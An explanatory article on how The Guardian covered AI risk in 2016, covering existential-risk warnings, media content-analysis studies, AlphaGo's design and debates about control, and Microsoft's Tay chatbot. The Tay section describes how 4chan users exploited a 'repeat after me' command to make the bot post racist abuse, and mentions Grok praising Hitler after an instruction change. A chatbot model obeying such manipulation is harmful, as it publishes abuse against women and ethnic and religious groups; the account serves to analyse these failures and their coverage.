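# The Guardian's coverage of AI risk in 2016: AlphaGo, Tay and Hawking's Cambridge speech

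## The Guardian and the AI debate around 2016

The Guardian is a British daily newspaper with a large international readership online. In 2016 it covered three widely reported events involving artificial intelligence (AI). Between 9 and 15 March AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. On 23 March Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot named Tay, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting abuse. On 19 October the physicist Stephen Hawking opened a research centre in Cambridge and said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

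The phrase "AI risk" can mean a chatbot's insults, lost jobs or human extinction. Anyone who claims that The Guardian "warned of AI risk" in 2016 therefore has to specify which harm they mean and who gave the warning, since a newspaper reports other people's claims and publishes both its own opinions and those of individual contributors.

### Reports, editorials and columns

The Guardian Foundation's *Types of Stories* (2024), a teaching sheet from a charity linked to the newspaper, gives the usual definitions of article types. A news report states the key facts and quotes the people involved, in the third person and without the writer's opinion. A leader, the British name for an editorial, expresses the newspaper's opinion and is unsigned; The Guardian heads its own "The Guardian view". A column is signed and expresses only its author's opinion. Features are harder to classify because they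 depend less on the day's news, experts sometimes write them, and they may include the writer's opinions. A feature on AI can therefore explain a program and then judge its dangers without labelling the judgment as opinion.

The Guardian's *Editorial Code of Practice* (2026) allows journalists to editorialise and campaign but requires them to distinguish between comment, conjecture and fact. The clause comes from the Editors' Code of the British press, which already contained it in 2016. "Conjecture" is the difficult word when the subject is AI, because nobody in 2016 could check a statement about what a far more intelligent machine would do. Such a statement stayed conjecture whether a columnist argued for it or a reporter quoted it. A reporter who quotes Hawking vouches that Hawking said the words. The choice of quotation and headline still matters, but it does not turn the claim into the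 newspaper's own view.

Editorials in turn depend on the paper's news reporting. Tom Clark, a senior leader writer, explained in The Guardian that he and his colleagues check facts "relatively carefully" but would not re-investigate a big claim from one of the paper's news reports, because their job is to comment on that reporting. Over three months, readers sent in 40 general complaints about editorials. Twelve alleged factual errors, and five of those led to corrections. Although that number is small, an editorial that repeats a news report's claim about AI still does not independently confirm it.

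### The Observer

In 2016, The Guardian's website also published articles from The Observer, a Sunday newspaper that dates from 1791. According to The Guardian's *History of the Observer*, Guardian Media Group bought the paper in 1993, and The Observer's staff moved into shared offices with The Guardian in King's Cross at the end of 2008. Guardian News & Media published both papers, but The Observer had its own editor, John Mulholland, who held the post from January 2008 until January 2018.

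The two papers have since separated. ABC News reported in *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold* (2024) that the group had agreed to sell The Observer to Tortoise Media, a news company that began in 2018, over the objections of its journalists, who went on strike for 48 hours. Tobitt (2025) writes in *Tortoise plans for The Observer* that the legal transfer took place in April 2025 and that The Observer's first dedicated website opened on 25 April.

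An article from 2016 with a Guardian web address may therefore be an Observer article, which a different editor commissioned. Calling an Observer column "The Guardian's view" gets the paper wrong and presents one writer's opinion as an institution's. The technology columnist John Naughton makes this distinction on his blog, where he introduces his pieces as "This morning's Observer column" in posts such as *Media credulity and AI hype*.

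### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The idea that AI might end humanity was already familiar when AlphaGo played its match. In December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had given a similar warning that October. Both men were describing an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future.

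They had in mind a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. In an Observer column, Naughton traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultra-intelligent" machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Newspapers sometimes used the word more loosely. In another column, Naughton himself defines "superintelligent" machines as having human-level general intelligence, a much lower standard. He thought even those were a long way off, and agreed with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

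Engineers in 2016 had machine learning, in which they build a program by having it find patterns in data or improve by trial, instead of writing every rule by hand. AlphaGo and Tay both relied on it, and neither was close to a superintelligence.

Some coverage of Musk's warning about AI left out his qualifications. On 24 October 2014, he was answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him as saying that if he were to guess at our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". The headline above the quotation drops both the guess and the "probably", as does a picture caption in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes the rest of the answer. Musk was "increasingly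 inclined" to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, and he compared AI developers to a man who summons a demon and feels sure he can control it.

The Guardian reported Musk's worries at least twice that year, in articles by Alex Hern on 18 June and Samuel Gibbs on 27 October. *Worries Musk*, a teaching text at the University of Manchester, combines the two articles. In it, Musk tells the American channel CNBC that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not for the return. He mentions the *Terminator* films, warns of "scary outcomes", and says people should try to make sure the outcomes are good. This is straightforward news reporting, and the alarm is Musk's. But it left readers picturing a killer robot from a film, with little idea of how a real program might become dangerous.

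Two open letters followed in 2015, and Hawking and Musk signed both. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had helped to found, published the first in January. It made a mild request for research on keeping AI reliable and beneficial. The second, in July, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, a danger that its signatories expected within years and that did not require superintelligence. The same famous people had now warned of extinction, called for research and backed arms control, which made the three easy to confuse. Scientific American lists Bill Gates, Musk and Hawking as joining Tegmark in the headlines. None of the four had made a career in AI research, although many of the letters' other signatories had.

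### What researchers counted

Ordinary coverage is hard to judge from a few famous warnings, so media scholars study it with content analysis, sorting many articles by fixed rules and counting what they contain. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, did this by computer for 3,098 articles from January 2010 to May 2021. The Guardian supplied the most, with 1,249, followed by Gizmodo (701), Wired (694) and The New York Times (454). An article qualified if "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appeared at least twice in its text, or once in its title or short description. Nguyen and Hekman do not mention The Observer, so their Guardian figure may well include Observer articles from the shared website.

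They were looking for frames, the angles from which articles present a subject, such as progress, danger or business. Instead of fixing a list beforehand, they let an algorithm group the articles by vocabulary. They kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and threw out any word that occurred in fewer than five articles or in more than 40% of them. Each remaining word then received a weight, which in its standard form is

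weight = (times the word occurs in the article) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of articles and n the number that contain the word. "Chess" weighs heavily in an article that keeps repeating it, because few other articles mention chess. The grouping method, k-means clustering, places a chosen number of centre points among the articles, assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves every centre to the average of its articles, and repeats until the groups settle. Nguyen and Hekman settled on 14 groups and named each after reading its ten most typical words. As a check, two people coded 210 randomly chosen articles by hand, and agreed with the computer about the frame in 90% of cases.

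The largest frame was "Robots in Culture", with 691 articles, more than a fifth of the sample. These articles dealt with AI largely as a matter of stories, art and general cultural talk, and their typical words included "fiction", "novel" and "series". Research came next with 564 articles, followed by consumer services and products (298), governance (294) and business (236). Games accounted for only 100. The typical words of that group included "chess", "match" and "champion" but not "Go", perhaps because the filter for common words removed it along with the verb.

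After reading 180 articles, Nguyen and Hekman compiled a dictionary of phrases that signal four kinds of risk: data bias (such as "discrimination" and "racism"), surveillance (such as "privacy"), cyber-war and cyber-crime (such as "cyber-attack"), and information disorder (such as "fake news"). Somewhat more than half of all articles mention at least one of these risks. The table shows how many articles mention each risk in four of the frames and in the whole sample.

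| Frame | Articles | Data bias | Surveillance | Cyber-war and cyber-crime | Information disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and games | 100 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 1 |
| Public discourse and information disorder | 113 | 26 | 25 | 17 | 65 |
| AI and governance | 294 | 204 | 175 | 45 | 41 |
| Robots in culture | 691 | 155 | 100 | 154 | 42 |
| All 14 frames | 3,098 | 931 | 756 | 621 | 279 |

The dictionary doesn't cover extinction or loss of human control, so an article that only quoted Hawking on the end of the human race would have scored zero. For the same reason, the low numbers in the games row show that writers on game-playing programs seldom mentioned privacy or discrimination, but not how often they worried about humans losing control of machines. The dictionary would, however, catch harms like Tay's racist messages. The figures are good evidence that journalists wrote a great deal about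 harms already under way, but they don't show whether existential risk was a large or small part of the coverage.

The results are more useful on timing. Across the four outlets, the yearly number of AI articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015 and kept rising to a peak in 2018. Articles that framed AI as a matter for government were rare before 2015. They grew from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and the frame became prominent mainly after 2017. Rivalry between the United States and China entered the news around 2016. The three events therefore came when AI was fast becoming a regular news subject, but before its regulation had become one.

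Nguyen and Hekman report less about The Guardian in particular. They scored the tone of each article from its vocabulary, with zero as roughly neutral. The Guardian averaged −0.02, between The New York Times at −0.15 and Wired at 0.08, while Gizmodo was the most positive at 0.32. Scores within The Guardian varied far more (a standard deviation of 1.01) than the averages of the four outlets did, so the newspaper had no uniform tone. Many writers contributed to its AI coverage, and only a few had more than 20 articles each, among them Ian Sample and Alex Hern, who had reported on Musk in 2014.

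However, Nguyen and Hekman report frames and risks only for the four outlets combined. These totals don't show how The Guardian framed AI in 2016, and an average over eleven years could hide a year that was quite unlike the rest. Nguyen and Hekman also concede that their method is poorly suited to studying metaphor, and they call for qualitative research to complement it. The earlier work they review includes a 2021 qualitative study in which Bunz and Braghieri examined four decades of news about medical AI. They found that journalists often presented AI as superior to human experts and that personifying it had become common. Nguyen and Hekman argue that such anthropomorphism, describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or character, draws attention away from the people who built the machine and should answer for it.

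Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined 760 articles published from January to August 2018 in six mainstream UK outlets, including The Guardian. Nearly 60% concerned the industry's new products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, which was nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gives this figure as a third of articles rather than sources. Musk's name appeared in 12% of the articles, four years after his remark at MIT.

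Brennen and colleagues concluded that the outlets amplified companies' self-interested claims and seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to the problems it was supposed to solve. They also found that left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy, while right-leaning ones stressed economics and geopolitics. The Guardian is left-leaning, so the pooled 60% may overstate how far it followed the industry's agenda. The count is also from 2018, which makes it indirect evidence about 2016.

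On his blog, Naughton called the study "a terrific piece of work". In the Observer column that followed, he set out the story he thought the big technology companies wanted told, which was that AI would have glitches but be good for humanity on balance, and that nobody could stop it. He described this narrative as one part fact, three parts corporate cant and one part fantasy from enthusiasts. The column appeared on the website of one of the six outlets in the study's sample.

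## AlphaGo: machine intuition, surprise and loss of control

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, Demis Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, logged each game as it finished. Each player had two hours per game and then three overtime periods of 60 seconds. DeepMind gave the winner's prize of $1 million to charity.

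| Game | Date | Winner | Moves | Course of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | AlphaGo | 186 | Close throughout, with complex fighting |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | 211 | Several of AlphaGo's moves surprised the commentators |
| 3 | 12 March | AlphaGo | 176 | AlphaGo won an all-or-nothing fight and with it the match |
| 4 | 13 March | Lee | 180 | Lee played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo erred at move 79 |
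| 5 | 15 March | AlphaGo | 280 | AlphaGo recovered from an apparent early mistake |

People often called Lee the world champion or the world's strongest player. Go has no single world title, but Lee had won 18 international ones, so "a world champion" is fair. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still uses that wording. Lee was one of the best players alive in March 2016, but "strongest" is harder to defend. Ke Jie, an 18-year-old from China, had led the Go Ratings website's list since 2014. DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (2016) reported that by the last day of the match the same site ranked AlphaGo fourth and Lee fifth. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* put Lee in the top three. The Jakarta Post (2016) reported that AlphaGo replaced Ke at the top of the Go Ratings list only in July.

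Some reports treated the match as a mixture of sport and technical progress. *Google's Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human*, Fortune's account of the third game (Morris, 2016), drew on The Guardian's reporting and called the win a decisive step forward for AI. DW described Lee burying his face in his hands after the last game, quoted his view that humans "still have a good chance", and mentioned possible uses in smartphones and health care, but did not mention danger. Readers need to know how AlphaGo picked its moves to judge the warnings that opinion writers drew from it.

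### How AlphaGo chose a move

In principle, a computer could play Go perfectly by working through every possible continuation. There are roughly b^d of these, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of a game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go. That makes about 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go, far too many for any computer to examine. A program therefore has to consider only some of the legal moves at each turn and judge positions without playing out every continuation.

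AlphaGo did both with neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple calculations whose numerical settings, or weights, the computer adjusts during training. DeepMind's team first trained a 13-layer "policy network" to predict human experts' moves, using positions from a collection of 30 million taken from an online Go server. The network gave every legal move a probability. On positions it had not seen in training, its first choice matched the expert's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system.

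To train the network to win rather than just predict expert moves, the team next had a copy of it play against earlier versions of itself. The copy received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for any move before the end. After each game, the training made the copy's moves more probable if it had won and less probable if it had lost. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead.

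A separate "value network" learned to estimate who would win from a given position. When the team first trained it on complete human games, the network memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on, but 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it instead on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

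During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations as branches. In each simulated line of play it repeatedly picked the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, P is the probability that the policy network gave to the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The term u is an exploration bonus that starts high for moves a human expert would be likely to play and shrinks as the search tries them more often. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it both with the value network and by quickly playing the game out to the end, and gave the two results equal weight. After many simulations, it played the move it had tried most often.

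The formula helps to explain both of the match's most famous moves. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 40% and another 0.01%, and their Q values are equal. The search must try the likely move about 4,000 times before the unlikely move has the larger bonus. The search can still choose an unlikely move if the simulations that reach it go well, because Q then outweighs the small bonus. But it may also neglect an unlikely move that deserves attention, including one by the opponent.

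Silver and colleagues first tested the finished program against other Go software, and it won 494 of 495 games. In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap, and experts had thought this was at least a decade away. But Fan held the second of nine professional ranks, and Lee held the highest. The Canadian AI specialist Jonathan Schaeffer was among those who expected Lee to win in March.

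### Naughton on intuition

John Naughton discussed the Fan Hui result in a column in January 2016, before the match in Seoul. He argued that because AlphaGo cannot explain its moves, its skill resembles intuition, the human ability to know something without being able to say how. He thought this would matter once the method was used outside games.

His starting point needs some qualification, because AlphaGo's engineers could inspect much of what led to a move. For one position from an informal game against Fan, Silver and colleagues show the estimated chance of winning after each candidate move, the policy network's probabilities, the share of simulations each move received, and the continuation the program expected. Fan played a different reply from the expected one, but said afterwards that he preferred AlphaGo's. Many human players could not give this much detail about their own moves,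 but it is still not the kind of explanation a teacher gives, such as "this stone protects the corner". The figures show how highly the program rated a move, but the reasons for the rating are spread across the networks' weights.

The comparison with intuition suits AlphaGo's policy network better than the whole program. The network needed about three thousandths of a second to rate the moves in a position, and it played well with no lookahead, which is quite like a master's glance at the board. The tree search is closer to deliberation, since it works through replies and counter-replies. Silver and colleagues thought the combination "perhaps closer to how humans play" than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, and it learned to judge them through training, whereas Deep Blue's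 engineers wrote its evaluation rules by hand. But the word "intuition" can also suggest that AlphaGo experienced the game as a human does, which a similar method doesn't establish.

Naughton's last step is the strongest. DeepMind's team had used general-purpose learning methods and openly hoped to apply them in other fields. An unexplained move in Go does little harm, because the rules settle who has won. A patient given an unexplained diagnosis, or an applicant refused a bank loan, has no such clear way to tell whether the decision was right, and may need the reasons to contest it. The AI risk here is of unaccountable decisions, which a machine can make without being superintelligent or having aims of its own.

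### The editorial "passing Go"

The Guardian gave its own opinion in the editorial "passing Go", published on 9 March, when AlphaGo had won a single game. The newspaper said the win did not bring human-like machines any nearer. It still feared the growing power of computers, for economic and political reasons. It expected greater inequality and jobs that demand less and less skill.

The two halves of the argument are consistent, because a machine can change what a person's work is worth without resembling a person, just as the power loom did without resembling a weaver. AlphaGo's design also supports the denial, at least for AlphaGo itself, since the program could only take in a board position and put out a move.

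The match is much weaker evidence for the economic half. A game of Go doesn't show who will own such programs, which employers will buy them or what will happen to wages. Those depend on markets, laws and bargaining, so someone could accept everything the editorial said about AlphaGo and still expect a different economic outcome. The result was evidence about the speed of change, because a program had done something experts had thought was a decade away. The Fan Hui match had already made that clear, and the first game against Lee made it harder to dismiss.

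Ten years later, the gap between machines' ability at Go and their ability at other intellectual work has narrowed greatly. Hassabis reports that a version of Google's Gemini model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad using an approach inspired by AlphaGo, and that its makers have since applied it to open problems in science and engineering. The editorial was right that AlphaGo was not human-like, but the win was an important step towards far more general machines.

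### Millar on surprise and control

The philosopher Jason Millar drew a more direct warning from the match, arguing that AlphaGo's surprising behaviour showed a loss of human control. His argument depends on the premise that people do not control a machine whose behaviour they cannot foresee.

The first premise is true, but it matters who was surprised and by what. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) quotes Hassabis speaking after the second game of "quite surprising and beautiful moves, according to the commentators". He was describing the surprise of professional Go players watching the game. DeepMind's staff were surprised by how well their program did what they had built it to do, and Google wrote afterwards that the 4–1 result came "to everyone's surprise, including ours".

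The best-known example is move 37 of the second game. According to Google's data, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but Hassabis recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. One of the program's creators said that the team had made only the data sets and the training algorithms, and did not control the resulting moves.

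The second premise does not hold in this case. DeepMind's team had fixed the goal of winning, and the search could choose only among legal moves. Aja Huang, a team member, placed the program's stones on the board by hand. Although nobody could have predicted move 37, everybody could predict that AlphaGo would next name a legal point on a Go board. Unpredictability was also the purpose of the exercise, because engineers who could foresee every move could have beaten Lee themselves.

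Some of the surprises followed from AlphaGo's training goal, which rewarded a win by half a point as highly as a win by fifty. AlphaGo would therefore give up territory to make a narrow victory safer. Commentators who expected a player to take as much territory as possible mistook these moves for slack play.

Game four is a harder case because AlphaGo's behaviour was both unforeseen and bad by its designers' own standard, and they learned of the weakness only when an opponent found it. AlphaGo had estimated the probability of Lee's move 78 at less than 1 in 10,000. TechCentral.ie reports Hassabis's explanation that the move made all the program's earlier searching useless, and that AlphaGo misjudged the position for a while afterwards. Hassabis said that the program found the move "very surprising", an anthropomorphic way of saying that it had given the move a low probability. David Silver,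 a leading researcher on the project, said that a strong player might be able to steer AlphaGo into hidden blind spots of this kind.

Even so, AlphaGo remained under human control in game four. It kept trying to win, as its makers intended, but played badly. This was a failure of reliability, and in a board game it led to one defeat. In a car or a power station, the same failure could kill people before anyone could step in, and the distinction between an unreliable machine and an uncontrolled one would then be little comfort.

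Millar's conclusion is more plausible outside games, where the conditions that held in Seoul are often missing. Designers often can't specify exactly what they want, so a program may meet its stated goal in a surprising way that defeats the purpose. There are also no rules that limit the program to a short list of harmless actions. Surprise is then a reason to check whether the goal and the limits are sound. AlphaGo's surprising moves passed that check, so the match isn't an example of the loss of control that Millar described, though it supports a warning about how people use such methods elsewhere.

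### Chinese and American newspapers

Curran, Sun and Hong compared Chinese and American press coverage of AlphaGo and its match with Lee, using a content analysis and a closer reading of how journalists distinguished human from machine. They found that Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present the program as harmless. They attribute the difference to culture and to the two countries' different understandings of Go.

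Sorting articles can show that two countries' newspapers framed a subject differently, but the explanation for the difference is less certain. The newspapers also differed in their owners, readers and relations with government, and any of these could have contributed. Curran, Sun and Hong did not study The Guardian, and a British newspaper may not have followed the American pattern. Their comparison is still evidence against treating alarm as the natural response to the match, since journalists in the two countries covered the same five games and presented AlphaGo differently.

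---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* The researcher recorded that the Guardian pages were marked as not to be used or sought elsewhere, and left it to you to confirm whether the stored copies could be used. I found no confirmation, so I did not use the copies of the first-game report, the pre-match explainer or "passing Go". The comparison of versions and the check on games two to five are therefore missing. I took the positions of Naughton, Millar and the editorial only from your brief. The Curran, Sun and Hong passage has no sample size or figures because I had only the abstract.

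## Tay: learned abuse and the question of blame

Eight days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that answered messages on Twitter in the style of a 19-year-old American woman. The company wanted to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds and to study how people talk online. Within a day Tay had posted insults against women, Jews and black people, praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust.

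Tay first tweeted on the morning of Wednesday 23 March 2016. It posted more than 93,000 tweets according to Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), and more than 96,000 according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours, so it averaged roughly 100 tweets a minute, far too many for staff to read before they were posted.

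On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on Friday in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that his team had given Tay filters and stress-tested it, but that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. He took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", and promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users.

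Tay came back online on 30 March. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, reported a tweet about smoking drugs in front of the police, but no racism or misogyny this time. Tay then got stuck in a loop and tweeted to its more than 200,000 followers, several times a second, that they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft made the account private and told CNBC that it had put Tay online by accident during testing.

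### Copying, adapting and unprompted replies

Microsoft described Tay's training material only as "public data", so outsiders have had to infer much of how the program worked. According to Neff and Nagy, Tay used the technology behind XiaoIce, Microsoft's popular Chinese chatbot. That system stores common conversations, searches them for ones that resemble the current exchange, and ranks the possible replies. Staff, including improvisational comedians, wrote some of Tay's material and gave it fixed replies on a few sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

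This mixture could produce an offensive tweet in several ways. The simplest was copying, which involved no machine learning. If a user typed "repeat after me", Tay posted whatever the user sent next. On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, traced how this command was discovered. Members of a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, had been baiting Tay since 11:00 on the first day without much success. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on the board. Thomas, who had no access to Tay's code, guessed that programmers had written the command as a rule during development and forgotten to remove it.

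Adaptation would mean that messages from some users changed the replies Tay later gave to others. Microsoft advertised this with the slogan "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets". Showing that adaptation made Tay racist would require finding a phrase that one user fed in and Tay later used with someone else. Thomas at first wrote that this had happened, but he withdrew the claim the same day after searching for examples and finding none. Adaptation is the most popular explanation of Tay's behaviour but has the least evidence behind it. His search does not rule it out, however, especially as Microsoft was deleting tweets.

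Tay also posted offensive replies that users had not dictated and that did not obviously echo their messages. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas thought the program had joined words that often occur together, with no grasp of whether the result made sense. The same sentence pattern could have produced a harmless remark about Jesus and Christianity. The associations might have come from Tay's original training data or from that day's messages, and one tweet is not enough to tell which.

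flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a blog post by a critic who looked through tens of thousands of Tay's tweets, blames dictation for almost all the objectionable ones. However, the critic published only a small, non-random sample. The Verge's reporter also found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies, but quoted others that nobody had asked Tay to repeat, including two contradictory remarks about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, one admiring and one transphobic. Most of the worst output was probably dictation, and some of it was certainly not.

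### The Guardian's articles

Elle Hunt's first report, "Tay, Microsoft's AI chatbot, gets a crash course in racism from Twitter", covered all three processes. Hunt wrote that Tay was in most cases only repeating other users' statements, but that AI by its nature learns from such exchanges. She also reported the Gervais reply, which came suddenly in a long and fairly banal conversation. The Verge credited the example to The Guardian. The critic at flyingpenguin called the example a stretch, because the newspaper had found only a couple of such cases among some 100,000 tweets. That is a fair point about frequency, but a single undictated reply is enough to show that dictation was not the only cause. Hunt's general claim about learning was weaker, because although it is true of many AI systems, nobody had demonstrated it in Tay's case.

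On 24 March Alex Hern wrote about the public relations damage to Microsoft. He quoted the company as well as Zoe Quinn, a video game designer whom Tay had insulted.

The Guardian's *Microsoft 'deeply sorry' for racist and sexist tweets by AI chatbot* (2016), which drew partly on Reuters, was less exact than Hunt's report. It said Tay had "quickly learned to parrot" hateful messages, which does not distinguish learning from copying. Its "typical example" was an insult to feminism that Tay sent to a user who had just posted the same words, so it was not evidence of a lasting change in Tay. The article also quoted Lee on the "coordinated attack" and on Microsoft's "critical oversight", but left out his acceptance of full responsibility two sentences later.

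Samuel Gibbs reported Tay's return in The Guardian's *Microsoft’s racist chatbot returns with drug-smoking Twitter meltdown* (2016). He recalled Microsoft's promise to wait until it could anticipate malicious users, and wrote that the company had switched Tay back on overnight. He did not mention that this was an accident, so readers would naturally conclude that Microsoft believed it had fixed the problem. Gibbs may have written before Microsoft's explanation was available, since Fortune added it to Meyer's article in an update.

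These four were news reports. Paul Mason's piece was a column, dated 29 March in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, with a headline saying that the "racist hijacking" of the chatbot showed how the internet teems with hate. The Guardian's Tech Weekly podcast also discussed Tay.

Microsoft had given Tay a young woman's personality, and Lee's apology refers to engaging "with her". Many writers followed the company and called Tay "she". The apology story and Gibbs's report both use "it", but they still describe a "tirade", a "dark turn" and a "meltdown". These words suggest that Tay's character changed, but a program that copies text on request has behaved the same way from the start. The headlines also affect who looks guilty. Hunt's presents Twitter as a bad teacher and Tay as its pupil, while Mason's presents Tay as a vehicle that racists have seized. Neither image includes Microsoft, which built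 the program and chose where to release it.

### Who was to blame?

The instructions on 4chan support Microsoft's claim of a coordinated attack, at least from late afternoon on the first day. But "attack" suggests a break-in, when users had only typed a command that the system accepted. Lee did not identify the vulnerability, and he did not mention "repeat after me" in his apology. Thomas thought the underlying fault was poor quality control, because engineers should have found and removed the command before launch.

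Quinn blamed the designers, saying in the remark Hern quoted that anyone designing a product in 2016 who did not ask how it could be used to hurt someone had failed. Sinders (2016), who had designed and tested chatbots, argued similarly in *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design* that a bot has a design flaw if people can teach it to be racist, and that Twitter's long history of harassment made the danger obvious. Microsoft's own precautions strengthen the charge, because its staff had prepared Tay for questions about Garner and about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that had targeted Quinn, so they knew users would raise such subjects. Sources at the company told BuzzFeed News, for *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, that Tay had some filters for vulgarity but no safeguards against deliberate manipulation.

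Lee answered this kind of criticism by saying that some 40 million people in China used XiaoIce happily. This is weak evidence about Twitter, because the Chinese networks were less public and the Chinese state restricts speech more tightly. He argued more convincingly that no company can foresee every misuse without trying a system in public. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, adds that the rules of politeness vary between situations and cultures, so they are very hard to program, and that a limit on learning bad things may also stop a system from learning good ones. Both arguments partly excuse replies like the one about Gervais, but not the repeat command, which had nothing to do with learning and which Microsoft could have removed without making Tay worse at conversation. Quinn's charge is therefore strongest for the tweets produced by that command, which did most of the damage.

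A company's own instructions can also push a chatbot towards abuse. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler after xAI updated it with an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) compared the episode with Tay.

Mason thought Tay exposed hatred that was already online. He was right in the sense that people wrote the words Tay copied. But dictated tweets are weak evidence of how common such hatred was, because a small group sharing instructions could produce many of them. Tay's unprompted replies would be better evidence, if their associations came from ordinary public text. Even then, Microsoft had chosen the data, the filters and the platform, so it had shaped what Tay reflected, as New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) argues.

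Mason and Quinn do not really contradict each other. If Twitter was full of hatred, Microsoft had more reason to expect what happened, so Mason's point counts against the company's defence. The users were still responsible for what they wrote and for trying to spread it, and Microsoft was responsible for releasing a program that would publish it under the company's name. Tay itself could not be responsible for anything, and Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, recommends that bots never should be. Bryson also praises Microsoft for accepting responsibility, but the company accepted it only for failing to foresee what happened, not for how it had built Tay.

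### How news outlets assigned the blame

In *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (2019), Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé analysed the content of 56 news stories about Tay from 13 outlets, including The Guardian, The New York Times, The Verge, Wired and several Spanish newspapers. Three people sorted the stories into five standard frames: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and responsibility. They also recorded whom each story blamed and whom it presented as harmed.

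To measure how well the three agreed, the study uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The coders' agreement score was 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Responsibility was the main frame in about half of the stories, and no story used the economic or moral frame. The table gives more detailed results.

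| What the coders recorded | Answer | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | Twitter users | 40% |
| | Microsoft | 17% |
| What caused the failure | An organised attack by users | about 33% |
| | Interaction between people and the software | 18% |
| | A fault in the machine-learning code | 14% |
| Who suffered harm | Tay | 33% |
| | Women and ethnic or religious groups | 12% |
| | AI as a technology | 9% |
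| | Twitter users or people in general | 9% |
| | Microsoft | 5% |

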